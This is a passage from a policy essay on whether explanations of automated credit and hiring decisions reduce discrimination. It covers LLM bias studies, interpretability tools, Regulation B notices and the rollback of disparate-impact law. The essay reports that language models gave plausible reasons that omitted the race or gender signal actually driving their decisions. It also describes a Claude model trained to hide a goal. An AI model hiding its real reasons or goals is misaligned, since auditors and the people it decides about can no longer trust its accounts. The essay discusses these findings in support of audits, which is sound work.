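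The gaps grew when the researchers added details a real employer would include, such as the company's name, location and culture. The gap for one model, Mistral Small, rose from 2 points to 11. Across all models and settings, the gaps in interview rates reached 12 points and consistently favoured Black over white candidates and women over men.

The researchers then looked at the written reasoning of three commercial models in the settings where their decisions were biased. Neither a keyword search nor a review by another model, GPT-4o, found a justification that mentioned race or gender. They also examined Claude 4 Sonnet, which its developer had trained to reason at length, in a setting where it chose Black and female candidates 10 to 11 points more often. For 63 résumés, the decision changed when the demographic signal did, and the reasoning never acknowledged this.

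Some of those 63 decisions might have changed on a second run with the same name, but chance is unlikely to explain the whole gap. The stated reasons may have been true, since a candidate can lack experience, but they left out the only thing that differed between the two versions. In a credit decision, that omission could hide an illegal principal reason.

Karvonen and Marks suggest that written reasoning may be more faithful on problems that a model can't solve without it. A model doesn't need written reasoning to screen résumés, because it can reach a yes or no directly and then give plausible reasons for either answer.

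But asking for reasons did affect the decisions. With the culture description from Meta, three commercial models had racial gaps of 6 to 9 points when they answered only yes or no, and no measurable gap when they had to reason first. The gap came back when the prompt told them to accept only the top 10 per cent of candidates. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (Tan, Khoo and colleagues, 2026) tested 4,100 versions of anonymised résumés in a Singaporean setting and found that asking for explanations may make bias worse. A duty to give reasons can therefore change a language model's decisions, as it can a judge's but not a scorecard's, but the change won't necessarily be an improvement.

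#### Removing race and gender from the activations

Karvonen and Marks then edited the internals of the open models. At each layer, they averaged the activations for texts about one group and subtracted the average for the other. After rescaling, this gives a direction $u$, and the projection $\langle v, u \rangle$ measures how strongly the activations $v$ signal one group or the other. The edit moves everyone's projection to the midpoint $b$ between the two groups:

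$$v' = v - \bigl(\langle v, u \rangle - b\bigr)\,u$$

If the average projection is 4 for one group and 2 for the other, every candidate's projection becomes 3. The researchers did this for race and for gender, at every layer and every word.

The edit cut the gaps to less than 1 point in most settings and less than 2.5 in all. It also worked when the only sign of race in the résumé was a college, such as Morehouse, which is historically Black. The directions came from a separate set of artificial texts, so an employer could use the method without knowing any real candidate's race. The models' scores on a general knowledge test fell by 0.1 to 3.7 points, depending on the model.

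Changing names and counting interviews revealed the bias without access to the model's internals, and an employer can run the same test on a rented model. Access to the internals made possible a repair that held up across prompts where written instructions had failed. It also gave some evidence about the cause. Removing the race direction greatly reduced the effect of the college, so the model was probably using the college as a proxy for race.

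### Fair decisions from a model that still encodes race

Tripathy and Buckmann, who work at the Bank of England but write in a personal capacity, looked for bias in the 12-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3, whose decisions appeared fair. They created 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications, with the two applications in each pair identical except for the applicant's name. The model approved 27.27 per cent of the applications with typically white names and 27.13 per cent of those with typically Black names, a difference of two applications.

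Inside the model, however, the average difference between the two groups' activations grew from layer to layer until the last, where it almost disappeared. The researchers multiplied this difference and added it back to see whether it could affect decisions. Adding it to the middle layers at 40 times its normal size turned nearly all of 32 approvals for white-named applicants into refusals. When the difference from a late layer was added to a middle one, 10 times its normal size was enough to reverse all 32. Pushing activations for Black-named applicants towards the average for white-named applicants had much less effect.

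Tripathy and Buckmann conclude that auditors who look only at decisions can miss a real danger. Their conclusion is only partly convincing, because applicants deal with the model as it normally runs, and there the signal had no measurable effect. Their better argument is that something other than an experimenter could make the signal affect decisions. They had another language model search for instructions that would do this, and under one of them the original model approved 37.6 per cent of white-named applicants and 10.0 per cent of Black-named ones. But that instruction told the model to take names into account, so an auditor who read it should have objected. Testing decisions under the exact instructions the lender uses, and repeating the test whenever they change, would also have revealed the disparity.

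Fuentes and Mueller (2026), in *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, come closer to finding a reason for a decision. They calculated an "expertise direction" by taking the average activations for sentences that express long experience and subtracting the average for sentences such as "I'm just starting to learn about this topic". Adding this direction to a small Gemma model's activations raised the share of candidates the model would hire from 49.6 to 74.6 per cent, and subtracting it lowered the share to 24.8 per cent.

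In a Llama model, subtracting the same direction cut the hiring rate from 95.3 to 41.2 per cent. But the model's ordinary decisions didn't follow its own expertise scores, so they seem to have depended on other attributes. An internal signal can therefore change a decision when researchers alter it strongly, even if it isn't the reason for the decision in normal use.

There is little other work of this kind on decisions about people. Researchers at the bank Capital One and at Northeastern University (Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini, *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, 2026) built a tool that shows how a text classifier's predictions vary with its internal features, but they demonstrated it on news articles. The hiring and mortgage experiments used invented or altered applications and were limited to open models. None of these experiments explains why a real applicant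 was refused, and there seems to be no comparable study of insurance.

### How much of a model tracing can explain

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The cases they published are successes, and even those cover only a small part of what the model computes.

Much of the loss occurs in the replacement model. The largest one for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million internal features, yet its normalised error in reproducing the neurons' output was still 21.7 per cent. When Ameisen and colleagues ran a smaller model's replacement without error nodes, its most likely next word matched the original model's in only half of a set of moderately difficult cases. Later designs do somewhat better. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) raises a score for how much of the influence in a graph runs through internal features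 rather than errors from 0.577 to 0.617. A score of 1 would mean that all of it runs through features.

Circuit tracing copies a model's attention patterns without explaining them, which is a more awkward gap for anyone interested in decisions. Ameisen and colleagues asked a model when the Second World War ended, with 1945 as option B. The graph showed little more than that the model answered "B" because it had marked B as correct, and didn't show how it recognised the correct option. Tripathy and Buckmann had their mortgage model answer "A" for approval or "B" for denial, and a lender might well do the same. The method could therefore fail on the format that makes decisions easiest to record.

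Internal features can also be too specific. Ameisen and colleagues found twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during", and no single feature was active on all twelve. A lender might find dozens of features for different ways of being in debt, and would have to decide which ones to combine before ranking any reasons, just as credit modellers must decide how to group inputs.

Sparse autoencoders have also had disappointing results. Tripathy and Buckmann applied them at four layers of the mortgage model and found no features related to race, although their other experiments had shown that the model contained this information. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey, lists further failures, including features that never activate, duplicate features, and sets of features that change when researchers retrain the autoencoder from a different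 random start. Two auditors could therefore find different features in the same model.

Interpreting attribution graphs is becoming less laborious. A researcher needs one to two hours to understand a typical graph and longer to test it, and Anthropic's examples were only tens of words long. At that rate, a lender with 10,000 refusals a year would need roughly six to twelve people working full-time. In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (Patel, Zhang and Hu, 2026), a language model did the grouping and labelling for 3 to 61 cents a graph. It found the intermediate step in 97 of 100 questions like the one about Dallas. On arithmetic, its labels were too coarse to show the structure researchers already knew about, so an automated account of 36 + 59 might well have missed the mismatch with the schoolbook method.

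### Whether a circuit could satisfy the law

A plausible explanation from a language model of why it refused credit isn't enough to satisfy Regulation B. A circuit graph could help identify the actual reasons. If the graph connects a sentence about card debt to the refusal, and suppressing the internal features in between reverses the decision, the lender has good evidence that card debt was a reason. To call it a principal reason, the lender would have to run the same test on the other possible reasons, at realistic strengths. It would also have to choose what to replace each signal with, which raises the baseline problem again.

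But a US notice only has to name the factors, and a lender can usually find them by editing the application. For example, it can remove the sentence about card debt and run the model again to see whether the answer changes. *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring* (2026) proposes a systematic version of this test, borrowed from experiments on human recruiters, which estimates how much weight a language model gives to each part of a candidate's profile without looking inside the model. Karvonen and Marks's experiments suggest that the results may hold only for the prompt tested, but the lender knows which prompt it uses and can test that one.

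A circuit seems closer to the account of the logic that European law requires. But the CJEU doesn't accept a list of every step, and even a pruned circuit graph often has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of arrows. Someone would have to reduce the graph to a few sentences and then test those sentences too. Producing the counterfactual that the Court suggested only requires running the model repeatedly.

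The case for interpretability is strongest for auditors, who have more time than applicants and can read technical evidence. Anthropic's researchers studied a version of Claude trained to pursue a hidden goal. The model tended not to reveal the goal when asked, but internal features related to it were active in every conversation the researchers examined. An auditor who could only ask questions might have missed the goal. Tripathy and Buckmann want audits to test both a model's decisions and its internals, and Karvonen and Marks recommend that employers consider internal edits like the ones they tried.

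Sceptics can point to the limits of current tools. A table in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) calls mechanistic interpretability "immature; not yet a compliance instrument" and lists researchers as its users. Barez and colleagues include false confidence from partial understanding among its risks. Lindsey and colleagues warn that their own methods could easily miss a problem in a model, so finding none is only modest evidence that none exists.

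That warning matters because complying with the law usually requires evidence that something is absent. A bank has to satisfy its supervisor that race doesn't affect its decisions, and failing to find a race circuit wouldn't do that. Testing the model on thousands of pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's name would come much closer. Finding a circuit is more useful after the model fails such a test, when the bank needs to know why it failed and whether a repair will last.

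A simpler option for a lender today is to use a language model only to extract facts from the documents, such as income or missed payments, and to make the decision with a scorecard. The reasons would come from the scorecard, and the applicant could check each extracted fact against the original document.

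## Whether required explanations reduce harm

In 1976, Congress amended the Equal Credit Opportunity Act to require lenders to give reasons for refusing credit. In its report, the Senate committee said it expected that lenders who had to explain refusals would be less inclined to discriminate. It also expected that applicants would learn where their finances fell short, and that those refused because of wrong information could correct it. Supporters of explainable AI add that a lender forced to give reasons will notice when it has built a bad model.

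All of these benefits depend on what people do next. To correct a mistake, for example, the applicant has to read the letter, suspect an error, get the file and dispute the entry. The credit bureau then has to fix it, and the lender has to look at the application again. If half of the cases that reached each of these six steps got past it, fewer than 2 per cent would end in a new decision.

Nobody seems to have measured whether requiring explanations reduces harm. Nearly every US lender has had the same duty to explain since the 1970s, so researchers have no obvious comparison group of similar lenders without it. The available evidence covers only individual steps between the explanation and a reduction in harm.

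### Mistakes in credit files

The best-known figures come from a Federal Trade Commission (FTC) study published in 2012. Researchers helped 1,001 consumers review their reports from the three national credit bureaus, and 26 per cent found at least one error that could have affected their score. After disputes, the bureaus changed the reports of 21 per cent of participants, and 13 per cent had their scores change. About 5 per cent moved into a better risk category, where lenders would probably have charged them less.

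In 2015 the FTC followed up with 121 participants whose disputes had not fully succeeded. Nearly 70 per cent still believed that something in their credit report was wrong, and half of those planned to abandon the dispute.

Newer figures are less rigorous. In a 2024 project by the magazine publisher Consumer Reports, 44 per cent of participants found an error, but they were volunteers, and people who suspect a mistake are more likely to volunteer. The CFPB received about 2.7 million complaints about credit reporting in 2024. An earlier CFPB review found that the three bureaus reported giving relief in fewer than 2 per cent of the 2021 complaints it examined, down from nearly 25 per cent in 2019. The bureaus blame much of the volume on credit-repair firms that file complaints in bulk, so neither the number of complaints nor the relief rate measures how often credit reports contain errors.

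These studies show that errors are common enough to matter, but they are weak evidence that refusal letters help. The FTC's participants found mistakes because a trained helper read the reports with them, which supports giving people access to their data, preferably with assistance. The letter's role is to give people a reason to check their reports.

The law also gives the companies that supply the data little reason to get it right the first time. Protect Borrowers' *Big Data & Big Errors* (2021), a report by an advocacy group, explains that a consumer generally cannot sue a supplier that fixes an error within 30 days of a dispute, whatever harm the error has already done. One example is Great Lakes, a student-loan company that misreported the accounts of nearly five million borrowers in 2020. A better explanation from a lender would not have changed the supplier's incentives.

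### Whether people can use the reasons

The nearest good evidence on whether required explanations educate people concerns credit scores. *Does Knowing Your FICO Score Change Financial Behavior?* (Homonoff, O'Brien and Sussman, 2021) reports a field experiment with more than 400,000 student-loan borrowers. Those who received emails pointing them to their score were slightly less likely to fall behind on their debts. So information can change behaviour a little, but these people already had loans, and the experiment did not test whether reasons for a refusal help someone get approved.

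*The explanation dialogues*, a small study by State and colleagues, tested how legal experts judge machine-generated explanations. The researchers contacted about thirty experts, and nine returned usable questionnaires. Participants played the internal legal adviser of a bank that used a random forest to refuse credit to anyone whose predicted risk was 0.5 or more.

Each participant saw a chart of SHAP values for the whole model, plus two of three explanations of a single decision: a SHAP chart, a table of counterfactuals, or a pair of if-then rules. They judged these for two customers whom the model had rated as high-risk, one correctly and one wrongly.

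The chart for the whole model did worst, and participants found it useless for contesting a decision. One suspected it was misleading, because it seemed to suggest that moving money from savings to a current account would help. A small majority thought the counterfactuals would help a customer contest a decision, and participants were evenly split on the individual SHAP chart. They strongly doubted that that chart would let anyone check whether the decision was lawful and fair, and they were also sceptical that the counterfactuals would. One participant thought the counterfactuals would let customers verify their data, but another could not see how an individual would use them to assess discrimination.

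Participants' answers differed little whether or not the refusal was correct, so the researchers merged the two cases. With nine people, this is weak evidence, but it counts against the hope that an explanation will help people recognize a wrong decision. The study also measured opinions, and had no comparison group that received a plain letter or nothing. Its best-supported finding is that several participants wanted ordinary written text instead of charts.

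### Explanations that make people agree

Explanations can also affect people in unintended ways. Schoeffer, Kuehl and Machowski (2022), in *There Is Not Enough Information*, showed people automated loan decisions with varying amounts of explanation, and those who got more information rated the process as fairer and more trustworthy. That is a good result if the process deserves that rating, but if it doesn't, a lender could reduce complaints just by explaining more.

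More experiments have studied people who use a model's advice to make a decision, as a loan officer or human reviewer would. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2021), people judged product reviews and answered law-school entrance questions with help from an AI system about as accurate as they were. Explanations made them more likely to accept the system's answer, whether it was right or wrong. People who saw explanations did no better than those who saw only how confident the system was.

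Reading the full model may not help either. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues asked people to estimate apartment prices with a model's help. Participants who could see the model's short formula were better at predicting its output, but worse at noticing when it was badly wrong about an unusual apartment. The extra detail may have distracted them.

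In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023), however, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues gave people mazes to solve with an AI system's suggestions, and found that explanations reduced blind agreement when they made an answer much easier to check than to work out from scratch. This finding applies well to lending, where a reviewer can check "utilisation: 80 per cent" against a card statement in a minute but has nothing to check a chart of attributions against.

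### Reasons from a drop-down menu

The duty to explain can deter discrimination only if lenders expect to be penalized for giving false or evasive reasons. The most detailed recent case is a settlement with Earnest, a student-loan company. *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender* (Massachusetts Attorney General's Office, 2025) presents it as a case about AI. Earnest denied the allegations and settled without admitting any of them.

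The Massachusetts Attorney General's *Assurance of Discontinuance*, the settlement with Earnest, describes how the company allegedly produced its notices. Employees who declined an application picked one to three reasons from a drop-down menu. Earnest's models used facts about the applicant's education, including the school's rank and its "cohort default rate", the average rate at which its former students default. Various versions of the menu left out some of these facts. If the real reason was missing, the employee chose another. Earnest later used a model to generate reasons automatically. When that model failed to produce a specific reason, the case went to an employee who could not see why the application had failed.

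The cohort default rate was also central to the discrimination claim. The attorney general alleged that it made Black and Hispanic applicants more likely than white applicants to lose points. The rate was part of a scorecard for refinancing loans, with variables and weights chosen by people, until Earnest removed the rate in September 2017. Anyone at the company could have read the scorecard, but the attorney general alleged that nobody had tested how it affected different groups.

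Suppose the lender in the loan example took off two points for each percentage point of the school's default rate. Two graduates with identical finances could then score 610 and 590 if their schools had default rates of 5 and 15 per cent. The second graduate could learn from an accurate notice that the school had affected the score, but not that Black applicants as a group lost more points this way, because that fact isn't in any one applicant's file.

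Nothing in the settlement suggests that a refusal letter prompted the investigation, and there seems to be no public case in which an applicant's notice first exposed a discriminatory model. Notices can even help conceal discrimination. In 2023 the CFPB found that Citibank employees had singled out credit card applicants with Armenian-sounding surnames, refused many of them and given false reasons in the letters. The employees did this even though they knew they had to explain their decisions.

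Enforcement cases cover only the lenders that regulators caught, so they can't show how many others the duty to explain deterred. They do show a more modest benefit, which is that regulators can act on a false reason without any statistics about race. A false reason is itself a violation, and a regulator can prove it by comparing the letter with the model. Massachusetts made separate claims about Earnest's notices and its discrimination, and the claim about the notices would have stood even if the discrimination claim had failed.

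### Whether the duty changes the models

The duty to give reasons has had a clearer effect on model builders than on applicants. Researchers at Wells Fargo and Equifax recommend fixing the direction of each input's effect, partly so that a credit model's reasons will make sense. Górski cites a survey of the financial sector in which binding law was one of the main motives for internal rules on explainability. In a survey of AI in legal practice, where no comparable duty applied, users cared more about effectiveness than explanations. The surveys covered different industries, so they only suggest that the law made the difference.

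Górski also reports that banks tend to choose simple models that are accurate enough, and use their readability mainly to improve them. Applicants still benefit if this removes faults. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) gives a well-known medical example of a fault that ordinary testing would have missed. In the data it describes, pneumonia patients with asthma died less often than others because hospitals had sent them straight to intensive care. A model trained on these data learned that asthma lowers the risk of death, and could have led a hospital to send such patients home.

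Testing the model on held-back patients would not have exposed this, because their records contained the same pattern. The researchers found the asthma rule by inspecting the model themselves, and they needed some medical knowledge to recognize the problem. A lender could make the same mistake if it had always given extra help to borrowers with a past default and then trained a model on their repayments. The asthma case supports a duty to build or inspect readable models, but it offers little support for requiring letters to individuals.

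Earnest's settlement goes in that direction. It requires the company to have methods for ensuring that it uses interpretable models and can validate every reason on every notice. The company must also test for discrimination every year, record the decisions it makes when developing new models, and stop using school rank and cohort default rate.

### What outcome testing finds

A basic outcome test compares approval rates. If a lender approves 60 per cent of white applicants and 45 per cent of Black applicants, the ratio is 0.75, below the 0.8 threshold US regulators have long used as a warning sign in employment. The gap doesn't prove the lender did anything wrong. In a traditional disparate-impact claim, the lender can reply that its practice serves a legitimate business need, and the other side can still win by showing that a less discriminatory practice would serve that need as well.

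Such tests can also clear a lender. In 2019 customers complained publicly that the Apple Card, issued by Goldman Sachs, gave women lower credit limits than their husbands, and the companies' staff could not explain why. New York's Department of Financial Services examined data on nearly 400,000 applicants in the state and reported in 2021 that it had found no unlawful discrimination, though it criticised the poor explanations. Better explanations might have prevented the scandal, but no number of individual explanations would have shown whether women in general got worse terms.

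Outcome tests also cover people who never receive a refusal letter. Under Regulation B, a borrower who accepts a worse rate than they asked for generally gets no statement of reasons. *Consumer-Lending Discrimination in the FinTech Era* (Bartlett, Morse and colleagues, 2022) used mortgage records to show that Black and Hispanic borrowers paid higher interest than white borrowers who posed the same risk to the lender. These borrowers had been approved, so a refusal notice could not have alerted them to the difference.

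The FinRegLab and Stanford study also tested whether explanations could help a lender find which inputs cause a disparity. Removing the few inputs that seemed to drive a disparity did little to reduce it. Software that searched through many versions of the model found some with smaller disparities and nearly the same accuracy.

Outcome testing has weaknesses. Outside mortgages, Regulation B generally forbids lenders to ask applicants about their race, so testers have to guess it from surnames and addresses. Aggregate results also don't show whether a particular applicant's file contains an error. And the parties may disagree about how to respond to a gap between groups. The civil rights law firm Relman Colfax tested Upstart's model as an outside monitor, under an agreement that followed an advocacy group's complaint about the company's use of education data. When the monitorship ended in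 2024, the firm and Upstart could not agree on whether a less discriminatory version of the model was accurate enough to adopt.

#### Adding a human reviewer

Human review has a mixed record. Massachusetts alleged that, until 2018, Earnest's underwriters could override the model's recommendations on approval and price. No written policy governed these exceptions, similar applicants sometimes got different results, and staff messages mentioned underwriters' own biases. A later model for new student loans was allegedly designed at least partly to replicate these outcomes.

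Reviewers can also defer too much. Górski gives the example of the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which officials relied on a risk-scoring system's discriminatory results because they had no further insight into them. Reviewers are most useful when they have something definite to check, such as a disputed figure, and the authority to act on what they find. An outside audit is better for questions about the whole system, because the auditor can see the model, the data and the results for every applicant, as New York's regulator did.

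### Federal law after the disparate-impact changes

US federal agencies have meanwhile abandoned much of the law that gave lenders a reason to test outcomes. An executive order of April 2025 directed them to drop disparate-impact liability as far as possible, and that July the OCC told its bank examiners to stop looking for disparate impact. Regulation B had referred to an "effects test" since 1977, according to NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections*. The CFPB removed the reference in a final rule in April 2026, and CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002* now states that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not recognise disparate-impact liability. Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026) reports that the agency received about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed. The rule was due to take effect on 21 July.

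The FTC followed in August with its *Federal Trade Commission Policy Statement Regarding Disparate-Impact Claims and “Unfair Discrimination” Claims*, which gives the fullest case against judging lenders by outcomes. It argues that the credit act never authorised disparate-impact claims, that a gap may reflect inequalities the lender did not cause, and that companies will balance their decisions by race to stay out of court. It also objects that guesses about race from names and addresses have high error rates. Cooley's *FTC Is Latest Federal Agency to End Disparate Impact Claims* reports that the agency then relaxed obligations in three earlier settlements.

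The second argument is correct, but it supports letting the lender justify its practice, which the traditional claim already allows. The FTC thinks this defence gives little protection in practice. The complaint about guesswork is also fair, although the obvious fix would be to let lenders record race for testing.

For most consumer loans, federal law still requires accurate notices, which cannot reveal differences between groups, but its main enforcers no longer treat an unjustified difference as a violation. Lenders may keep testing for such differences, but they face less legal risk if they don't. Plaintiffs will need evidence of intent, such as internal emails, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Fair Lending Enforcement Curbed Under Trump CFPB’s Final Rule* (2026).

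Notices could become more useful as evidence in such cases. The FTC stresses that judges are experienced at detecting pretexts. A lender that gives one reason in its required letter and another in court has to explain an inconsistency that would not exist without the letter.

People can still bring outcome-based claims under several laws. Mondaq's *Regulation B Rulemaking Finalized* (2026) points to the Fair Housing Act, which covers mortgages, and to state law. Deliberately using a neutral factor as a stand-in for race still counts as intentional discrimination. Berry's *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* (2026) explains that disparate impact in employment is part of Title VII, a statute that agencies can decline to enforce but cannot repeal. The FTC's policy statement also does not override state law.

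The Earnest case shows how much might come to depend on state law. Massachusetts alleged that using the cohort default rate violated the federal credit act and therefore the state's consumer protection act. If the CFPB's rule stands, that argument becomes much harder to make. But the state also alleged that both the practice and the failure to test for disparities were unfair in their own right. Those claims don't depend on the federal effects test, and the rule doesn't affect the claim about inaccurate notices.

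The courts may strike down the rule. The National Urban League and an association of community developers sued the CFPB over it in Massachusetts on 29 October 2026, according to *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026), a press release from one of the groups representing them. It was the second suit against the rule (Law360, *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules*).

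### Explanation as a means of self-advocacy

The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh (2022), in *The Right to Explanation*, defends explanations on grounds that do not depend on error rates. She argues that because institutions make decisions that shape people's lives, people need to be able to plan around the rules and object when an institution misapplies them. She calls this informed self-advocacy. A lender could have equal approval rates and still leave all its applicants unable to plan or object.

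This seems right about what outcome testing leaves out, but it sets a standard that most required explanations don't meet. To plan or object, an applicant needs to know the rule and how it applied to them, and a US notice can consist of just three or four factor names. The legal experts in the explanation dialogues had trouble using much richer material. Self-advocacy also takes time and confidence, so a system that relies on it will correct more mistakes for people who have both. The best remedy is to help people, as the FTC's researchers did when they went through credit reports with consumers.

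Selbst and Barocas (2018), in *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines*, accept that explanations can respect people's autonomy and help them act, but are more doubtful that explanations help people judge whether a decision has a good basis. Seeing a rule is enough to judge it when the rule is "refuse anyone with an Armenian surname", and people tend to assume that this holds generally. But they can fully understand a rule based on an unexpected pattern, such as the link between late bills and car accidents, and still have no idea whether it is fair.

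They would therefore have developers document why the model is the way it is: what they chose to predict, which data they used and what alternatives they rejected. A company can write this record to make itself look good, and an applicant may never see it. But an auditor can compare it with the model and the results, and a record written during development is harder to tailor to a later dispute.

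### Asking for a justification instead

Górski would go further and have the lender's letter justify the decision as a court would, based on the facts of the case and the relevant legal and contractual terms. He argues that technical explanations arose to meet developers' needs, and that consumers need knowledge they can act on, which raw output from explanation methods doesn't supply. A lender that sends such output complies on paper but leaves the applicant no better off, which he calls a "regulatory fiction".

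He has some evidence for the premise. In studies he and his colleagues ran, lawyers found technical explanations unlike anything they normally worked with. The explanation dialogues also support the premise. But he doesn't report a test of whether applicants do better with justifications. He suggests that language models, constrained by a layer of fixed logical rules, could eventually draft the justifications.

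Earnest's drop-down menu shows the danger of writing justifications after the decision. An employee who cannot find the real reason and picks a respectable one produces something close to a justification, and a language model would do this more fluently. Any justification sent to an applicant therefore has to include the factors that actually produced the result, which still requires the technical explanation that Górski wants to leave behind.

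His proposal works better before the lender starts deciding applications. Earnest would then have had to explain to a supervisor why other people's defaults should count against a graduate who attended the same school, and the supervisor could have asked which applicants would lose points as a result.
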